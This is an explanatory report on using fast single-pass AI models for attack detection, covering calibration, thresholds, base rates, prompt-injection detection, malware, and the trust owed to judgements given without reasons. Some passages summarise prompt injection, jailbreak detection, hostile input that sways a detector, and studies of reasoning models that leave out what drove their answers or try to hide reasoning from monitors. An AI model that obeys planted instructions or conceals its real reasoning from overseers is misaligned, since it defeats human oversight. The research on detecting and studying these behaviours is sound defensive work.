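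Games of chance give a clearer test because the correct probabilities are known. For a fair coin toss, Jev gave heads a probability of 80% and Bongard gave it 50%. Bongard's training had included questions with exact probabilities, which may explain its success. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) also compared Jev's answers with known distributions. The median score for choices was 0.771, and rose to 0.978 after a correction that assumes Jev has a hidden third answer, "I don't know".

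Adding such an option to the list may not solve the problem. *Jev in Medicine* included 162 questions whose right answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared five open System One models with an eight-billion-weight version of Gemma that can write text. On sentences designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, the System One models with at least four billion weights had calibration errors between 0.030 and 0.087. Gemma's error was 0.144 when Delaunay read its next-word probabilities and 0.378 when it wrote its answer in a structured format. This is good evidence that those System One models were better calibrated than Gemma on this test, but their training also differed, so it doesn't show that writing caused Gemma's poor calibration.

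### Asking the same question in different ways

Li and colleagues tested whether Jev's answers to related questions were consistent. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In a sentence pair, the second sentence could follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it applied and whether it didn't, which gave 480 pairs of opposite questions. Jev's probabilities for the two questions in a pair should add up to 1.

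They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, again without reasoning. They took its probabilities both from its next-word predictions and from numbers it wrote.

| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

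Jev was the most coherent of the three, but its error was about five times what its small random variation between identical requests would produce. It tended to give each label too high a probability. The probabilities of the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and their sum exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Most of the error was in uncertain cases. When Jev's first probability was between 30% and 70%, the pair's total differed from 1 by 0.142 on average. When that probability was at least 90% or at most 10%, the average difference was 0.018.

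Qwen's next-word probabilities erred in the other direction, even when the model was confident. It gave the label "follows from the first sentence" an average probability of 11%, but gave the statement that this label did not apply only 42%, when the two should total 100%. Its written numbers leaned towards "yes" instead, so part of the incoherence came from how the researchers read the answer. They note that models that reason may be more coherent, but this experiment didn't test that.

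Sending several questions in one request can also change the answers. In Delaunay's tests, a System One model with 0.8 billion weights changed between 11.7% and 22.4% of its yes-or-no answers when the request included another question. A related model with four billion weights changed at most 0.2% of its answers. Li and colleagues found that sending Jev ten questions at once changed its answers no more than repeating a single question did.

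### Programs that act on a threshold

These errors matter most when software acts on a probability without human review, because the wording of the question can then determine whether the software blocks a connection. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Jev's two answers fell on the same side of 50% in 32 of the 480 pairs (about 7%), and Qwen's next-word probabilities did so in 200 (about 42%). Software that asked both questions could send such cases to an analyst.

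If exactly one explanation can be true, asking a single question with all the explanations as options is safer, because their probabilities must then add up to 1. But a threshold that works for separate yes-or-no questions may not suit the combined question. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed between the two formats by nine percentage points on average.

The "confidence" figure transfers even less well between models. For probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, Jev's formula gives 0.4. Delaunay found that the smaller open models use a different formula, which gives about 0.14 for the same probabilities. A program that accepted answers with a confidence above 0.3 would accept this answer from Jev but reject it from the smaller models.

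Choosing the threshold from past cases can help a lot. To detect unfair clauses in online contracts, Deußer and colleagues replaced the standard 50% threshold with thresholds set on 1,000 training examples. This raised Jev's score from 0.50 to 0.75 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It made no difference on the German contracts, because Jev couldn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to work.

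Jev's probabilities may also be too coarse for rare threats. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, found that Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01, and none of the 2.4 million answers they collected was zero. If Jev gave each of the invented company's 100,000 daily connections a probability of at least 1%, that would imply at least 1,000 attacks a day, when there are only 100. Suppose that missing an attack costs $100,000 and blocking a harmless connection costs $100. A program that minimised the expected loss would block any connection with a probability above about 0.1%, so it would block all the company's traffic.

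## How well do fast models detect attacks?

A detector's recall means little without its number of false alarms, because a program that blocks every connection stops every attack. Since September 2026, researchers have tested System One models on network traffic, login records, malicious prompts, insecure code and malware. Some scores are impressive, but most come from tests in which attacks are far more common than on a real network.

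### Jev on network connections

*Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) tested Jev as an intrusion detector on 2,000 connections from NSL-KDD, a public dataset long used in intrusion research. Of these, 874 were normal and 1,126 belonged to attacks. For each connection, Jev received measurements such as the duration and the number of bytes sent, but not the content. It gave a probability that the connection was an attack, and the program raised an alarm if this was at least 50%.

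The researchers gave the same records to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model from Google, which reasoned briefly before answering. They also tested a random forest, a conventional classifier that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Each request to Jev and Gemini included a few labelled connections, and the forest was trained on those connections. The last column of the table covers 300 attacks of types missing from the collection's training data.

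| Detector | Labelled examples | Precision | Recall | Recall on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 97.2% | 65.4% | 62.2% |
| Jev | 5 | 95.3% | 77.8% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5 | 94.2% | 82.6% | 71.3% |
| Random forest | 5 | 59.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 | 79.4% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Random forest | Full training set | 97.1% | 63.1% | 26.3% |

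Five examples, one for normal traffic and one for each of four broad kinds of attack, raised Jev's recall by 12 percentage points. Further examples made little difference. Gemini caught more attacks overall, but Jev did slightly better on the unseen types once it had examples. With five examples, the two models disagreed on 118 judgements of unseen attacks, and Jev was right in 74 of them. With 20 or 40 examples, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

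Much of that lead came from attacks in which an outsider tries to gain access to a computer on the network. Jev still caught only 15% of the unseen ones when given five examples, compared with 7% for Gemini.

With five examples, the forest caught every attack but also flagged about 764 of the 874 normal connections, so its perfect recall is worthless. With the full training set, it made few false alarms but missed almost three quarters of the unseen attacks. We would expect this from a detector that has learned a particular set of attacks very well and then faces distribution shift. But the 50% threshold was part of the problem, because the forest ranked attacks above normal connections about as well as Jev did.

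Jev's clearest advantage was its price. With five examples, a million judgements would cost about $74, compared with $1,651 for Gemini. The invented company with 100,000 connections a day would pay about $7 a day for Jev and $165 for Gemini. Jev was also faster, taking 0.3 seconds per judgement compared with Gemini's 2.4. Both are much slower than a conventional classifier on the company's own computers, so Severo and colleagues suggest using such models for a second look at alerts rather than for filtering all traffic. They acknowledge that NSL-KDD doesn't represent modern networks, and they didn't test whether Jev's probabilities were calibrated.

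### What the scores mean when attacks are rare

The 95% precision comes from a test in which more than half of the connections were attacks. Precision falls when attacks make up a smaller share of connections, so an analyst on such a network could trust fewer of the alarms. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument famous among security researchers. It showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

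Axelsson introduced the problem with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. He said this result often surprises people, including himself.

The precision formula gives a similar result for Jev. With five examples, it flagged about 43 of the 874 normal connections, a false-alarm rate of 4.92%, and its recall was 77.8%. If one connection in 10,000 is an attack,

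precision = (0.778 × 0.0001) / (0.778 × 0.0001 + 0.0492 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0016.

Only about one alarm in 630 would be real. The table shows how the same detector would perform on a million connections at different base rates.

| Share of attacks | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56%, as in the test | 438,000 | 21,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,780 | 48,700 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 49,200 | 1 in 630 |

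If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, finding one real attack would take more than 50 hours at the lowest base rate. At one attack in 100, it would take a little over half an hour. A company might get closer to half an hour by using Jev only on connections that another detector has already flagged. However, those connections are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so Jev's false-alarm rate on them might well be higher.

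Rarity also changes which detector looks best. Gemini raised more false alarms than Jev, so at one attack in 10,000, about one in 800 of its alarms would be real. About one in 390 of the fully trained forest's alarms would be real, but the forest had the lowest recall in the table. An analyst with little time might prefer the forest, but a company worried about new kinds of attack would have good reason not to.

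Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but this test is too small to show by how much. For half of Jev's alarms to be real at the lowest base rate, it would have to keep the same recall while flagging only about one normal connection in 13,000. The test's 874 normal connections are too few to measure a rate that low. Even a detector that flags one normal connection in 300 would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

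### Security training and stated rules

Jev is a general model, but *SecJev* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents four open System One models trained specifically for security. The models have 0.8 to 9 billion weights, and most started from Kev, an open model that works much like Jev. Their 14 tasks range from deciding whether a login needs attention to spotting false messages between vehicles.

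Training improved all four models on every task. For the model with four billion weights, average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 94.5%, though the gains differed between kinds of task. The smallest model reached 90.3% after training, about 20 percentage points higher than the largest model without training.

| Kind of task | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule (6 tasks) | Has this account passed the limit for failed logins? | 84.6% | 99.9% |
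| Judge text returned by a tool (3 tasks) | Does the text contain a planted instruction? | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| Infer a label from measurements (5 tasks) | Did this traffic come from an attack? | 50.5% | 85.2% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row show that a fast model can apply a rule it has been given, but they provide little evidence that it can find intruders. A program worked out the correct answers from the stated rule and the recorded events, so a company could run such a program and be right every time. The login records had no labels showing which logins belonged to attacks. A fast model's ability to apply a rule is still valuable if the events are described in untidy language.

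The model did worst on vehicle messages. It was right 70.3% of the time about whether a message had been manipulated, and 69.2% of the time about the type of attack, if any. More training might not help much. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI and cybersecurity looked at 100 questions of the kind in the last row, and both thought the evidence was sufficient for only 28 of them. In the vehicle tasks, the reviewers often had only a short history of messages and didn't know where the vehicles were.

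On one collection of network traffic, the reviewers agreed with each other on only 11 of 20 questions, yet the model matched 98.8% of the collection's labels. It may have picked up patterns too faint for people to notice, but it may also have learned quirks in how the data was recorded, which wouldn't help on other traffic. When Chen and colleagues tried the model on traffic from a different source, with four solved examples in each request, it caught 94.6% of the attacks but flagged 14.2% of the harmless connections. If one connection in 100 were an attack, about 6% of its alarms would be real.

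The improvement seems to come from the security training rather than from anything special about System One models. A language model given the same training and answering with a single symbol averaged 94.4% accuracy. Neither model wrote out any reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

### Prompt injection and the 50% threshold

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a text, hoping that an AI system will read and obey them. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 116 short texts, 60 of which contained such an attack. In 98.2% of all possible pairings of an attack with a harmless text, Jev gave the attack the higher probability of being an attack. However, at the usual 50% threshold it caught only 30 of the 60 attacks, with no false alarms.

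Jev ranked the texts in nearly the right order but gave many attacks probabilities below 50%, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. Jev does not always need a lower threshold for security questions, however. On a related task, detecting attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, Deußer and colleagues used separate training examples to choose a higher threshold of 85%. This improved a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.72 to 0.83.

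Ranking can also be much worse on other prompt injections. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) cites a study by Lan and others that pooled several sets of such attacks and measured a calibration error of 0.541 for Jev. To miss no more than 1% of the attacks, a system using Jev would have had to send about 93% of all inputs for further checking, which would have saved hardly any work. On a different set of prompt injections, the security-trained model from SecJev caught 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged about a third of the harmless texts, the opposite of Jev's problem on the 116 texts.

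### Insecure code

Jev can also choose from a long list of possible problems. In *JevVibe*, Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi (2026) asked it which of 50 known types of weakness appeared in each of 1,916 pieces of code. One type lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Jev's first choice was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 33.5% for the best of six open language models. The right answer was among Jev's top five choices 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than for GPT-5.6-Sol. The test cost 28 cents with Jev and almost $16 with GPT-5.6-Sol.

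A shortlist like this could help a programmer who already knows that something is wrong. But all the code in the test came from a collection of insecure examples, so the test doesn't show whether Jev can tell insecure code from safe code, which is the harder problem for a company with millions of lines of mostly sound code.

Rezvani and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were good enough to act on. A language model wrote 1,916 programs and then tried to repair them, using either its own diagnosis or Jev's. An automatic checker passed 63.5% of the programs before repair, 66.1% after repairs based on the model's own diagnosis, and 70.7% after repairs based on Jev's. With Jev's help, the model fixed 228 of the 700 programs that had failed, but it also introduced problems into 89 that had passed. The researchers didn't try repairs based on GPT-5.6-Sol's diagnoses, which might have been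 just as helpful. They also didn't test Jev's calibration.

### Malware and the limits of a single verdict

TypeSafe's terms forbid using Jev to analyse malware, so Basciano and colleagues tested 11 other System One models on Windows programs. The models read a text description of each program, including the functions it uses and the strings it contains. The researchers set each threshold on separate files so that it would flag about 1% of harmless files. This makes the results easier to apply than an overall accuracy figure. The table shows the results for CLM-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, and for a simple formula that used no language model.

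| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask CLM-8B whether the program is malware | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Ask it 32 narrow questions and combine the answers | 57.9% | 1.2% |
| Train a classifier on its internal numbers | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| Combine the last two methods | 93.5% | 1.5% |
| Apply a simple formula to basic facts about the file | 88.2% | 1.9% |

The first and third rows use the same model and the same descriptions. The model's internal numbers contained most of the information needed to recognise malware, but its own verdict reflected very little of it. A poor single-pass judgement therefore doesn't prove that a model missed the relevant pattern. But the researchers needed thousands of labelled programs to extract that pattern, and access to the model's internal numbers, which Jev's users don't have.

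The 32 narrow questions were about particular behaviours, such as whether a program encrypts files for ransom. Combining the answers worked better than a single verdict for all 13 models in this comparison, two of which were ordinary language models. This fits TypeSafe's advice to split a complicated question into simpler ones. Decision trees trained on labelled programs combined the answers much better than a fixed rule that treated the behaviours as independent.

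Even the best method's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.8% when it was tested, with the same threshold, on malware from another source and an earlier period. The simple formula, which had done worse on the familiar malware, caught 66.5%. The best method still tended to score the unfamiliar malware above harmless files, which suggests that much of the loss came from the threshold. A company could set a new threshold, but only after collecting and labelling some of the unfamiliar malware.

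Small technical changes can have a similar effect. To fit CLM-8B onto a laptop, the researchers stored its weights less precisely. The ranking of files hardly changed, but recall at the old threshold dropped from 90.3% to 52.2%. A company that tested the full model and then installed the compressed one might not notice the drop, because it would also get fewer false alarms.

### How far the tests carry over to real use

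Misleading tests were common in security research long before System One models existed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the detector got some benefit from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as data from after the period it was being tested on. More than half tested their detectors only in a laboratory, and more than half didn't properly consider attacks on the detector itself.

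Arp and colleagues give the example of a neural network for spotting intrusions, which its developers had tested on recorded traffic from a small network of cameras and similar devices. During the recording, malware called Mirai spread through the network. When Arp and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the neural network caught 88.2% of the malicious packets, while a rule that only counted how many packets arrived every ten seconds caught 99.6%. The attack had changed the traffic so obviously that almost any method would have found it, so a high score was little evidence of the neural network's ability to detect attacks.

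Another example is a detector trained to tell malicious Android apps from harmless ones. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese stores and the harmless ones came from Google's store, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store. The detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, and one of its strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google's store. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

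The newer studies avoid some of these mistakes. Severo and colleagues kept the labelled examples separate from the test connections and compared Jev with simpler detectors. Basciano and colleagues tested on malware that appeared after their training examples. They also removed clues unrelated to a program's behaviour, such as the year in its timestamp. In an early trial, the year alone had separated malware from harmless files fairly well.

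NSL-KDD is old and public, and nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether Jev was trained on it. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers using a well-known dataset add recent data, which Severo and colleagues have not yet done. None of these studies ran a detector on a company's live traffic. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Risks of Jev* that hostile text in the input can change Jev's decisions, so attackers can also target the detector itself.

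The differences in cost and speed probably carry over best to other networks, because they depend mainly on the length of the records and not on whether the attacks are realistic. Recall and false-alarm rates are much less likely to carry over. A company can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily by running a detector on its own traffic for a week without acting on the results. If attacks are very rare, nearly everything the detector flags will be harmless, so the share of connections it flags is close to the false-alarm rate. Recall is harder to estimate, because the company would need a good sample of real attacks, including kinds it has failed to notice.

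## Can a judgement be relied on if no reasons can be given for it?

A detector's recall and false-alarm rate measure its performance over many cases, not why it flagged a particular connection. A System One model can't provide an explanation either, because it outputs no text. Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify a belief, and courts and legislators have faced similar questions about police officers, sniffer dogs and software.

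### Goldman's reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Justification therefore depends on how a belief came about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. If someone has good evidence that a colleague is honest but believes it only because of wishful thinking, the belief is unjustified, because wishful thinking often leads to false beliefs. Eyesight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it should presumably be well above half.

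People can meet this standard without being able to give reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chicken-sexer who reliably tells male chicks from females but doesn't know how she does it. Many people would say she knows that a chick is male simply because she is so reliable. If so, an analyst might be justified in believing an equally reliable detector.

But the detector has to be reliable about the particular thing the analyst believes. The detector on the invented network classifies 98.99% of connections correctly, but only about 8% of its alarms are real attacks. An analyst who believed every alarm was an attack would usually be wrong, so reliabilism wouldn't justify those beliefs. It could justify the weaker belief that each alarm has about an 8% chance of being real, which may be reason enough to investigate.

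### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism in 1980 with the story of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's similar story from 1990, a surgeon implants an accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him, and it makes him form true beliefs about the temperature. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is unjustified, and Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, although both beliefs came from reliable processes.

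Some reliabilists accept that Norman and Truetemp have knowledge. Goldman instead distinguished two kinds of justification in 1988. A belief is strongly justified if the process behind it is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community considers the process reliable and the believer has no reason to disagree. Norman's belief is strongly but not weakly justified, while a belief based on a horoscope, in a community that trusts astrology, is only weakly justified. The airport officers who watched passengers for signs of stress arguably had weak justification, because their agency had taught them the signs, but there was little evidence that they had the strong kind. If a detector is accurate but nobody has tested it, its users' beliefs are, like Norman's, strongly but not weakly justified.

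Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, thinks the two sides may be describing different kinds of knowledge. He uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from responding correctly to the world, and reflective knowledge, which also requires some view of one's own reliability. Truetemp has only animal knowledge. A shift manager deciding whether to act on an alarm needs reflective knowledge.

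A person can have good reason to trust a source without an explanation of each judgement it produces. If Truetemp checked his temperature beliefs against an ordinary thermometer for a month and they matched, he would have good reason to trust them, even if he never found out about the device. The two stories therefore give much more reason to distrust an untested source than an unexplained one.

### Checking a detector against itself

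A check on whether a judgement is reliable has to be independent of that judgement. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge without any prior reason to think it works. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. One explanation of what goes wrong is that her investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge.

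A security team makes Roxanne's mistake if it records a connection as harmless whenever its detector clears it, then uses those records to measure recall. On the invented network, the detector catches 90 attacks and misses ten. The records would list the ten missed attacks as harmless, so the measured recall would be 90 out of 90, or 100%. Repeating the measurement every month would make the team more confident without revealing the missed attacks.

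### Which record applies to this case?

Even an accurate record can be hard to apply, because each alarm belongs to many groups and the detector may be more reliable for some than for others. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose that 900 of another company's last 1,000 alarms came from its head office, where 873 were real, and 100 came from a new branch, where only 27 were real. Overall, 90% of the alarms were real, but an analyst looking at one from the new branch should use the figure of 27%.

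James Beebe proposed that, among cases that the same kind of process handles, we choose the broadest group that contains the case in question and can't be divided in a way that changes the success rate. If the branch's alarms are equally reliable on every day of the week, the analyst has no reason to consider only Tuesdays. Critics reply that this rule may not always pick out a single group, or may shrink the group until "reliable" just means "right this time". A security team has a similar problem when the most relevant group contains only three earlier alarms, which is too few to show much.

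Reliability also changes over time. Weather forecasts have improved over the past few decades, so a forecast deserves more trust now than the full record would justify. A detector may get worse as attackers learn to avoid it. Last month's record is then more relevant than last year's, but it contains fewer cases.

New information can also undermine a judgement from a source with an excellent record. Suppose Alice sees a vase that looks red, and a friend tells her it is a white vase under a red light. She should no longer be sure it is red, although her eyesight is as good as before. Similarly, an analyst should doubt an alarm about a large transfer if the head of IT phones to say she started the transfer herself.

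### Reliability without looking inside

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a version of reliabilism for computer simulations, which carry out too many steps for anyone to check. It builds on Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. Most large neural networks are probably opaque in the second sense too.

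Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Goldman didn't require people to justify their trust in a process, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability, so the researchers aren't in Norman's position. These methods may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer the question of where the chain ends.

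They identify four sources of evidence for reliability. The last column of the table applies them to a detector.

| Source | In a simulation | In an attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the program solve its equations correctly, and do the results match measurements? | Does the installed program match the tested one, and are its verdicts right on known cases? |
| Robustness analysis | Do differently built models agree? | Do separately trained detectors flag the same connections? |
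| History of successes and failures | How have earlier uses turned out? | How has the detector done on similar networks? |
| Expert knowledge | Do specialists find the model sensible? | Do analysts find the inputs and thresholds sensible? |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source on its own, because it may reflect one person's peculiarities, and they consider verification and validation stronger. But verification is less informative for a detector than for many simulations, because no equation describes what an attack looks like. An airflow simulation, by contrast, can be compared with well-established equations. Verification can still catch some serious faults in a detector. For example, a simple comparison with the original would have revealed that the malware model lost much of its recall after compression.

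Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He contrasts it with attempts to justify trust through transparency, by showing how an algorithm's internal functions and variables produce its output. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three problems for the theory. The first is whether warrant passes from the sources of reliability to the results, the second is whether anyone can assess a device's reliability without considering its internal features, and the third is opacity about errors.

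Not knowing which features a detector relies on is particularly serious in security. If all the known attacks happened at night, the detector's record can't show whether it relies on the time of day. Examining its internal workings, if anyone could do it, would reveal this before attackers started attacking by day. Testing it on daytime attacks would too, but only if somebody thought of trying them.

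### Do stated reasons show what drove a judgement?

Research on people gives grounds for caution about the obvious remedy, which is to make the system explain itself. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

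Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory, as an onlooker would, instead of observing its real cause. An analyst who says "The unfamiliar address worried me" may well be right, but the analyst's confidence is weak evidence that the address was the cause.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on language models for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

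In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All these models are more than a year old, and rates for current ones may be quite different.

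Written reasoning seems to reveal more when a model can't reach its answer without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that on such tasks, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a program that monitored their reasoning. A model makes a single-pass judgement without writing anything, so it leaves no reasoning to monitor. If an analyst asks a language model why Jev flagged a connection, the language model can only offer a theory, because it has no access to Jev's internal calculation.

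A more direct test is to change one fact and run the model again. If moving a transfer from three in the morning to three in the afternoon cuts the model's estimated probability of an attack from 83% to 20%, the hour mattered. A human analyst can't be tested as cleanly, because they will remember the first version. The test can mislead if the hour and the address are each enough to raise the alarm. Changing one at a time will then make no difference, and the analyst running the test may wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

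A stated reason can also be useful without being the cause of a judgement. Mattey describes Lehrer's example of Mr Raco, a racist who believes out of prejudice that members of a certain race are prone to a disease. Raco later becomes a doctor and finds good evidence that they are. Lehrer thinks Raco now has knowledge because he has the evidence, whatever caused the belief. Similarly, an analyst can check the claim "this computer has never contacted that address before", and it is evidence of an attack whether or not it influenced the detector.

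### Hunches, tips and sniffer dogs

American law mostly requires police to have checkable reasons of this kind for a stop. In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with decades of experience, noticed two men on a street corner. He couldn't say exactly what had first drawn his attention, except that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He watched them take turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in total. Suspecting a robbery, he stopped and searched them and a third man, and found two guns.

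The US Supreme Court upheld the search in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), but held that a hunch isn't enough to justify a stop. An officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify it. Detective McFadden's intuition led him to watch the suspects, but their repeated trips to a shop window justified what he did next. The Court also allowed officers to interpret facts using their experience, so trained intuition still has some influence on which inferences seem reasonable.

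The Court later decided a case that resembles Norman's, *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told police in Florida that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Court held the search was unlawful because the police had no reason to think the caller was reliable or knew about the gun. The caller turned out to be right, but that didn't make the search lawful.

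A source that can't give reasons may still be acceptable if someone has tested it. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a sniffer dog's alert can justify searching a car if the dog has performed well in a proper training or certification programme, though the defendant can dispute the evidence. The Court preferred controlled tests to records from the street, partly because when a dog misses drugs in a car, usually nobody finds out. This is close to reliabilism, with Durán and Formanek's added requirement that someone can vouch for the process.

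A drug dog's good test result doesn't show how likely a particular alert is to be right, because drugs may be much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the tests. Intrusion detectors have the same problem, and a court that accepted a fast model because of its test scores could overlook it.

Requiring reasons for each stop also doesn't prevent discrimination. Suppose 100 travellers in each of two equally large groups have paid in cash and booked at the last minute, and that these facts are enough to justify a search. If officers check for these facts in only one group, they will search 100 people from that group and nobody from the other. Each search would be equally well justified, so the discrimination would show only in the overall figures.

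### Passenger screening in the EU

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with software that screens air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, police units compare booking records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". These criteria might pick out, for example, passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug smugglers often use. An official must review every match individually before the unit passes it on. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people the software had picked out were false matches.

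The Court nevertheless let the screening continue, on a narrower reading of the directive. It accepted that so many errors limited the system's suitability, but held that the system could still help to fight terrorism and serious crime, provided the human review worked properly. The unit may not pass on a match unless the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. A match is therefore much like McFadden's first impression, in that officials can use it to decide which passenger to look at but need further grounds before they act.

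The Court also held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. In that case, officials couldn't review the match properly, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy because they couldn't show that the result was discriminatory.

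The scope of this prohibition is unclear. Rotenberg (2022) reads it as a red line for machine-learning techniques. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), the lawyer Janneke Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and thinks it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions. A model whose weights are frozen after training doesn't change its own criteria, so the wording of the prohibition may not cover it. But the Court's concern about opacity applies to a large network whether or not its weights are frozen.

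Gerards also doubts that giving the work to people solves the problem. Officials who create profiles from their own experience can rely on stereotypes too, and it is far from clear that they make fewer mistakes or are easier to understand. She thinks the procedural safeguards are more useful. The Court requires records of how the unit processed the data and clear criteria for reviewing matches. Passengers needn't see the screening criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

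### Intuition and calculation in security software

Amoore (2014), in *Security and the incalculable*, argues that calculation based on written criteria is itself political, even though such criteria can look more objective than a hunch. She starts from an exchange in the 1930s between Turing, who divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity, and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Turing insisted that people can make predictions with mathematics. Wittgenstein replied that mathematics itself predicts nothing and is more like a grammar, which is useless until someone applies it in a calculation.

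Amoore sees the decision trees and attribute-based algorithms in security software as this kind of grammar. They combine facts about people, and the way they combine them has effects in the world. Ten yes-or-no facts about a booking, for example, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Arithmetic can determine which combination a passenger has, but someone has to choose which combinations should lead to a search, perhaps guided by an intuition about what smugglers do.

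This choice is harder to see in a trained network, but people still make it. Developers choose the training cases and decide what counts as a correct answer, and users set the threshold. Amoore's argument is a good reason not to treat a criterion as neutral just because a computer applies it. It doesn't show that the criterion is inaccurate. People can still test that by comparing its results with what passengers were carrying.

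### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 lists many policing and border systems as high-risk, including those that help police assess someone's risk of offending and those that assess the security risk of a person who wants to enter the EU. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and to come with enough information for users to interpret the output. The people who oversee a system must understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to disregard its output or stop the system.

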